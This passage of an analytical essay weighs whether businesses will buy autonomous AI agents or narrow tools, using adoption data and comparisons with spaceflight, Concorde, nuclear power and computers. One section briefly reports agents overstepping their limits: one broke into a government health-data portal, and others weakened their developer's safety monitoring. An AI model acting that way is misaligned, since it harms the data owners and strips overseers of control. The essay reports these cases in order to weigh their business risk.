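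Claude Code worked for less than a minute in most turns in the study, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Models at the time could complete programming tasks that took people several hours, so most users gave them far less than they could handle. Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions that agents took through business software, and that only 0.8 percent of the actions could not be undone. These estimates rely on Claude's own judgment of the records and predate the strongest current models, and Anthropic benefits from showing that customers use its agents safely.

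### Business surveys and abandoned projects

Official surveys avoid the bias of a seller's data but measure use more crudely. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In mid-2025, about 9 percent of them had recently used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau changed the question late that year to cover use in any part of the business, the share rose to about 17 percent. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. Among large firms, the share was 55 percent.

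These surveys show that AI use was still far from universal in 2025, especially among small firms. They don't show whether firms bought tools or agents, since a bakery that once asked a chatbot to write a menu and a bank with a thousand agents can each count as one user.

In a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of about 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe, 42 percent said their company had abandoned most of its AI projects, up from 17 percent a year before. The survey covered AI projects of every kind, so it can't show that agents fail more often than tools. A company that tries ten cheap experiments and keeps two may also be doing well, even though it has abandoned most of them.

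The most quoted figure on agents is Gartner's June 2025 forecast that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner sells advice on such projects and did not publish a method that others could check. It also complained that many sellers had relabelled ordinary chatbots and automation software as agents, so some of the cancelled projects will have involved tools rather than agents. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15 percent of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, so quoting only the cancellation forecast gives a misleading idea of what Gartner expects.

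Surveys by companies that sell AI suggest why projects stall. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, the obstacles business leaders named most often were connecting agents to existing systems (46 percent), access to good data (42 percent) and getting staff to change how they work (39 percent). These answers support the economists' point that organisations change slowly. However, a survey by a company that sells agents probably includes few people who decided against buying one.

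### How agents perform on paid work

Two studies from autumn 2025 tested AI on paid work and got very different results. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. Other professionals then compared AI and human work on these tasks without knowing which was which. They rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human in just under half of cases.

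In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architectural drawings, games and animated videos. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5 percent of the projects. Both studies predate the models that companies now use, so their success rates are out of date, but the gap between them is still informative. The GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and required only one document or a small set of them. The freelance projects took people far longer on average, and one broken file could ruin the whole delivery. A company may therefore succeed in using AI for well-defined tasks even if the same model would fail at a freelancer's entire job.

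Agents have improved most at programming. FrontierCode 2.0, a test launched by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, scores software changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported the following month that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest of the models it compared. The test uses hard problems, so engineers will accept a larger share of an agent's routine work. But maintainers would still have to reject or repair about half of the best agent's work on problems this hard, which helps explain why customers pay so much for coding agents and also keep their engineers.

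### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that does something nobody asked for can harm its owner much more than one that wastes time by failing a task. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about AI systems acting on their own. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most from May or June. One of its agents broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the government did not learn of this until September. ABC News described two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

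These cases do not show how often incidents happen, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, or how many incidents companies never noticed or did not disclose. Codex alone had about 20 million weekly users in August. But even rare incidents can affect a buyer's decision. If one task in 10,000 caused $500,000 of damage, the expected cost would be $50 a task, about half of what the agent saved in the break-even model.

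The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as limits on what an agent can reach, would reduce this cost. The incidents therefore give companies a reason to restrict agents' freedom, and some reason to choose tools for sensitive work. They have not stopped customers from buying agents, since OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter after most of the published cases occurred. But many customers did not yet know about the cases, so figures for late 2026 and 2027 will better show whether the incidents affect demand.

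### Narrow, general and humanlike products compared

The best-selling agents run on general models, and their makers are extending them from programming to other office work. Businesses seem to be buying narrower products too. The "everything else" in Menlo's estimates, which presumably includes most software for a single department or industry, grew as fast as chatbots.

In robotics, narrow machines far outnumber humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, nearly all of them arms and other machines for particular factory jobs. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, or about one for every 40 industrial robots, and many of those went to researchers, exhibitions and trial projects. The humanoid market is very young, and sales of industrial robots in the 1960s would have looked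 equally small, so the ratio is a poor guide to demand in 2040.

Humanlike conversation is harder to measure, because people can treat any chatbot as a friend. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games and role-play. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a small share of them is still millions of people. The study would also have missed most people who mainly want a companion, since they could use an app made for that.

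Character.AI was the best known of those apps. Its users talk to invented characters, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. When the company tried to sell itself, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it said that the service would continue and that most users' data would go to the new owner, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

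The low price of one company with unusual problems does not prove that humanlike AI is unprofitable. The lawsuits concerned harm to young people who used the product heavily, which suggests strong interest in it. Google had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology in 2024, and in late 2025 the company stopped minors from having open-ended chats and lost some of its keenest users. General chatbots with memories and personalities had also become good enough to compete with it. The low price does suggest that popularity is hard to turn into profit when most users pay nothing and some are children. Finding out whether people will pay for companions would require several years of revenue data from many such apps, along with the number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude for the same purpose.

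### Whether the spending will be repaid

None of these figures can show whether investors will get their money back. If the $730 billion of capital spending in 2026 buys buildings and equipment that last six years on average, they cost about $122 billion a year, before electricity, staff or any profit. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $118 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the computing companies also use their equipment for search, advertising and other customers, and receive only part of the AI companies' revenue. It also covers only one year of investment. If the four companies spent the same amount every year, the annual cost would reach $730 billion in the sixth year.

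Another year of rapid revenue growth could close the gap. You and Bye calculate that the two AI companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But if the next few years were like OpenAI's flat autumn, much of the spending would be wasted. A small survey suggests that buyers are still waiting for returns. In Battery Ventures' *Survey says agentic AI penetrates the enterprise*, only 16 percent of 100 senior technology managers saw a positive return on more than half of their AI projects. Battery invests in technology companies, so any bias is probably towards optimism.

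Sales also overstate demand when the seller charges less than its costs. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received in the third quarter. Much of that spending went to developing future models, so OpenAI may not lose money on each task. But nobody knows how many customers would stay if prices had to cover all its costs. Anthropic came close to covering its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, losing about $1.3 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its sales are better evidence that customers will pay what agents cost, at least while it can still raise money to make the payments it has promised.

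A collapse in AI shares would not show whether customers prefer tools or agents. Agents could do a large share of the world's office work while competition keeps prices so low that sellers earn almost nothing. Similarly, the satellite-phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network. New owners bought the network for about $25 million, and Iridium still carries calls from ships, aircraft and polar stations.

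## Whether the space comparison fits AI

In Premise 3, humanlike autonomous AI corresponds to the crewed ship, and narrow tools correspond to satellites and probes. This comparison is informative only if the conditions that kept crews from going to Mars also apply to AI.

### Money, copies and physics

A crewed Mars expedition has mostly depended on one kind of customer, a government that wanted prestige, and a single president could turn it down. AI companies sell to millions of businesses and individuals, so no one customer can end the business by refusing to buy. The two cases are more alike at the most expensive stage, because only a few companies and their investors fund the building of data centres and the training of new models. Who pays therefore matters a great deal for how fast AI advances, but less for its form, since customers would still choose between tools and agents built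 on whatever models existed.

A Mars ship that can get only halfway is useless, so a government has to pay for nearly everything before it gets anything back. An agent that can work alone for ten minutes is worth buying, and the income helps pay for one that can work for an hour. In a comment on Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post that compares human-level AI to the Moon, a reader similarly observed that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful systems lie between current AI and human-level AI. Spaceflight had profitable steps too, since cheaper rockets earned money by launching satellites. But that money did not come from the things only a crew needs, such as life support, while customers do pay for each increase in an agent's autonomy. The space comparison fails on this point, and premise 3 depends heavily on the comparison.

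The space comparison also fails on the cost of an extra copy, at least for software. Apollo used up a new Saturn V on every flight to the Moon, and the whole programme cost about $51 billion per landing in 2025 dollars. A trained model is a file, so a company can copy it almost for free and then pay only for the computing each copy uses. If a model cost $5 billion to train (an invented figure) and its copies did ten billion tasks, training would add 50 cents to the cost of each task. Humanoid robots are more like spacecraft because each one needs a new body, so they could stay rare even if software agents became common.

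Nobody had built a Mars ship in 1969, and nobody has flown a crew to Mars since. But AI agents that work on computers already exist, and coding agents alone account for a large share of what American businesses spend on AI applications. This difference matters more than the others because what buyers do with a real product is better evidence than any analogy. The comparison fits better for a machine that can do every job a person can, including physical work, since nobody has built one.

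Physics makes travel to Mars expensive in ways that engineers could calculate long in advance. Evans's 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI* contrasts AI with Apollo. Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out from the Saturn rocket's specifications whether it would reach the Moon, but nobody has a comparable theory of why language models work so well, how much they can improve or how far they have to go. Evans also knew of no physical law that rules out AGI.

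AI does need electricity and chips. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Barak cited estimates that a model typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing to go from barely beating chance on a test to scoring nearly perfectly. He thought it might never be economical to build AI that surpasses people in every kind of mental work. Better methods can reduce these requirements, and prices have fallen a good deal since then. Such limits also have little effect on the form AI takes, because they raise the cost of capable tools as well as capable agents.

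### What the astronaut stands for

Even where the two cases are alike, people can match their parts in different ways. In premise 3, the astronaut stands for the humanlike agent. Astronauts can do almost any job aboard a spacecraft, but they are enormously expensive, and cheap specialised machines took most of those jobs. On this reading, buyers of AI will divide their money among many narrow systems, which people will direct from their desks as controllers direct probes from the ground.

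The astronaut can also stand for the person who operates a tool. Clarke gave his relay stations crews because vacuum tubes burned out, and von Braun wanted astronauts to change a telescope's film. Once engineers removed the need for these jobs, they left the person out. On this reading, the costly part of today's AI is the employee who gives a model instructions and checks its answers. Each improvement should remove some of that employee's work, until many systems run with hardly any human attention, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually conclude from the space comparison.

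Barak gives an example of this kind of replacement. From the 1700s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The electronic machine was named after that job, which it later eliminated. The change was slow, and NASA still needed human computers until the 1960s.

The history of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, the spy satellite on which automatic devices made the crew unnecessary, fits both readings. The crew can be seen as generalists beaten by a specialised machine, or as the operators of a camera that no longer needed anyone to work it.

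Rovers also fit both readings, because they are narrow and drive themselves, but they suggest a more specific rule. Engineers gave them autonomy because an answer from Earth takes minutes to arrive, while controllers can reach a satellite in Earth orbit in a fraction of a second. If companies treat AI the same way, they will give it the most freedom where waiting for a person does the most harm, as in share trading.

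The history of spaceflight probably can't show which of the two readings is right. Every generalist in space has been a person, so nobody can separate the cost of general ability from the cost of keeping a human body alive. The uncrewed spy satellite was cheaper partly because it needed no life support. An AI agent doesn't need life support either, which is a reason to compare the astronaut with the human operator when the argument is about cost.

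A defender of premise 3 could answer that general agents have serious weaknesses too, such as errors that people must spend time finding. That is a good objection, but the evidence for it comes from tests and sales of AI. Records of how much human time each task takes, and of whether buyers move from general models to specialised ones, would do more to settle the question than NASA's history.

### Supersonic airliners

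Crewed Mars travel is one of many possible reference classes. Supersonic airliners are a natural alternative because engineers did build them. Forecasts presented at an airline industry conference in 1967 put the market at 1,250 aircraft between 1972 and 1978, and one of Concorde's two makers expected to sell at least 250, according to FlightGlobal. *Concorde History* counts 20 aircraft built, of which 14 entered airline service, or one for every 89 in the forecast. It also puts the cost of the first four, which the French and British governments paid, at about £1.134 billion. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, American airlines all considered slower jets more economical, so none bought a Concorde.

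The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained the economics of supersonic airliners in *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a chapter of a 1980 report. By 1970 one would have cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an ordinary airliner of the same size. It could carry twice as many passengers a day, so its total operating costs were only 35 to 45 percent higher. But flying faster saves no fuel, and low sales kept the price of each aircraft high.

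The chapter also estimated how fares would divide the passengers between New York and Paris in 1995. If supersonic fares were 75 percent higher, about 35 percent of passengers would pay them. If they were only 25 percent higher, about 80 percent would. Since one supersonic aircraft does the work of two others, its share of the fleet is:

share of fleet = s / (2 − s)

Here s is the share of passengers. The two fares give 21 percent and 67 percent of the fleet, so a moderate change in price can turn a niche product into the usual one. Concorde never became cheap enough for that to happen. In the illustrative model of tools and agents, the agent already costs about a fifth as much per task as a person with a tool, before errors. Side effects may be the closer parallel, since sonic booms turned the public against supersonic flight and serious accidents could turn buyers against agents.

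In a 2014 talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski applied this case to computing. He said that Intel could probably build a 20-gigahertz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but that most people didn't need one. He was right about the speed of individual processors. He also thought the industry was turning away from very high performance, yet four companies now expect to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in a year, mostly in data centres.

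### Nuclear power

Nuclear power became a large industry but fell far short of the forecasts. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, expected the world to have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and 5,300 at most. At the end of 2024 it had 377, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000, as Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The actual figure was 98, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

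The forecasters had a good economic argument. After the oil crisis of 1973, they expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. They calculated that the savings would repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three to four years. Goodman and Krymm listed the obstacles, including finance, safety and public acceptance, but underestimated them.

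Gielecki and Hewlett also blame slower growth in electricity demand, rising operating costs and the unsolved problem of waste. According to The Wilson Quarterly, American utilities cancelled 40 reactor orders in the four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident was not the original cause. Despite these cancellations, reactors produced 21 percent of American electricity in 1993.

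Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, compare a scenario they call "AI-Fizzle" to nuclear power. In one version, the cost of making AI more reliable rises so fast that people remain the better choice for most jobs. In a separate scenario, "Futurama", AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but people still use it as a tool. The nuclear comparison is relevant only to how much AI people use, because customers get the same electricity from a reactor as from a coal plant.

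### General-purpose computers

In computing, general-purpose machines beat specialized ones. ENIAC, completed in 1946, could in theory do any calculation, but it mostly produced artillery tables, and people had to rewire it for anything else. Later machines stored their instructions, so one design could run any program. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, universal processors spread from a few military and space uses to more than two billion personal computers.

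Specialised chips were often much faster at their own jobs, but universal processors were improving by about 48 percent a year, which comes to a factor of 50 in ten years. A specialised chip that stays the same therefore loses its lead after:

years = ln(lead) / ln(1 + yearly improvement)

Between 2008 and 2013, general-purpose processors improved by only 8 percent a year. The paper also calculated how many specialised chips a buyer would need to justify the cost of designing them.

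| Specialised chip's initial lead | Yearly improvement of universal chips | Years until they catch up | Chips needed to justify the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 48% | 1.8 | About 1,000,000 |
| 2 times as fast | 8% | 9 | 81,000 |
| 100 times as fast | 48% | 12 | About 83,000 |
| 100 times as fast | 8% | 60 | 15,000 |

General AI models are improving quickly, so the next one may do a specialised model's job better. If progress slowed, specialised models would keep their advantage for longer and more of them would be worth developing. AI already combines general and specialised design, since general models run on specialised chips. But this case is only about generality, and a general model can be either a tool or an agent.

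### How the conclusion changes with the case

| Reference class | What happened | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed Mars flights | Nobody has gone | Hardly anyone buys humanlike agents |
| Supersonic airliners | 14 in airline service, against a forecast of 1,250 | Agents stay an expensive niche |
| Nuclear power | About a tenth of the forecast | Agents do useful work, but much less than people expect |
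| Universal computers | Displaced many specialised machines | General models do most jobs while they keep improving quickly |
| Human computers | Machines took over the job | The person drops out |

A slightly different choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion. According to FlightGlobal, faster transport has a long history of selling well, and Concorde is the one significant exception. Someone in 1967 who used all faster transport as the reference class would have had good reason to expect 1,250 sales. Evans calls it one of the most basic fallacies in technology forecasting to argue that people must be wrong now because they were wrong about something else before.

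It is better to choose cases by what caused the failure. Crewed Mars missions had a single reluctant funder, no income until the end and a huge cost for every trip. AI software has none of these problems to the same degree, so it is more like computers. Data centres are more like nuclear reactors, because companies have to raise enormous sums and persuade local residents to accept the project before earning anything.

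### Brooks's Moon and Barak's objection

In his 2020 post, Brooks instead compared early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have effects just as large. But he compared human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aeroplane can reach however much engineers improve it. Getting there would take something like a rocket, which works on different principles.

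He added that nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Human-level AI might be similarly hard to reach.

Brooks admits that he held his beliefs before he found the analogy, so it illustrates his view but is not evidence for it. The analogy also differs from premise 3, because his Moon stands for a goal that AI cannot yet reach, whereas people could probably have reached Mars if somebody had paid. He expected that improving the basic design of 2020 would not be enough to reach that goal, even in a hundred years. Large neural networks have since proved major mathematical conjectures, though robots still struggle with housework. Even the history he chose is not very discouraging, since people landed on the Moon 66 years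 after the first powered flight.

Barak objects to saying "AI is like X". He thinks people can safely say only that one aspect of AI is like X, or that certain systems are like X when people use them in a certain way. He calls modern AI a fundamentally new kind of thing, but he values metaphors as aids to intuition and uses them himself, including the forklift.

One of his examples is the "stochastic parrot", a critical description of language models as systems that string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Barak says this is literally true of how they are trained, but misleading about what they can do. By his calculation, the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, predicted the next piece of text only slightly better than a smaller version, with a probability of about 18 percent compared with 14. But it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94 percent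 accuracy, compared with 9 percent for the smaller version.

Premise 3 is too broad by Barak's standard. A safer claim would be that humanoid robots, like crewed spacecraft, need expensive hardware for every unit. Barak agrees with part of the argument's conclusion, but for reasons unrelated to space. He wrote on Windows on Theory that somebody will eventually build an AI resembling an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubted that most powerful AI systems would be like that.

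Analogies can also affect what people build. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 of them, including AI as a tool, an agent, a helper for workers and a substitute for them. In the Soviet Union, official philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and the dominant view became that computers were only "tools to think with". Researchers turned to managing large complex systems instead of building thinking machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987. If enough investors or officials believed that advanced AI had to be a tool, they could similarly help make it one, but that would not show that the analogy had been sound.

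### If AI spending fell as NASA's did

The most plausible remaining version of the space argument is about money. NASA's funding fell steeply after 1966 while its technology was still improving, and the same could happen to AI if investors stopped expecting a return. If the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell by just over two-thirds, as NASA's share of non-defence spending had by 1973, it would drop from about $730 billion a year to $230 billion, roughly what they now spend in one quarter.

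A fall like that would probably slow the development of new models and could bankrupt some companies, but it would not necessarily favour tools. NASA's cuts did not simply favour machines over astronauts. They threatened robotic exploration too, and human spaceflight still received about half of NASA's money fifty years later. Crews lost work to machines where the machines did the same job for less money, whether budgets were rising or falling.

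Existing agents would also survive a crash better than Apollo's hardware did. Once NASA stopped making the Saturn V, the United States could not keep sending people to the Moon. A trained model doesn't wear out, and some developers have published theirs for anyone with suitable computers to run. Those computers will eventually need replacing, but a crash might make them cheaper at first, as companies sold surplus equipment.

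Alternatively, prices could rise because sellers could no longer rely on investors to cover their losses. This would hurt agents more than tools, since agents use more computing. In the illustrative model, the tool uses $1 of computing and $120 of labour per task, while the agent uses $10 of computing and $15 of labour. If the price of computing rose by a factor of k, the two would cost the same, before errors, when:

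120 + k = 15 + 10k

This gives a k of about 11.7. For a job in which each unnoticed error costs $1,000, k is 9.4. By comparison, OpenAI would have to roughly double its prices to cover its recent costs at the same volume of sales. In this example, the agent would still be cheaper even if computing became several times more expensive.

A long slowdown could affect the form of AI in two other ways. Agents would become reliable more slowly, so companies would keep people checking the agents' work for longer. Specialised models would become more attractive, just as specialised chips did when general-purpose processors began improving more slowly. That would make AI narrower, but a narrow system can still act on its own, as a robotaxi does.

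Humanoid robots would be among the most vulnerable products. Their makers have sold few of them and depend mostly on investors, much as a Mars expedition would have depended on a government.
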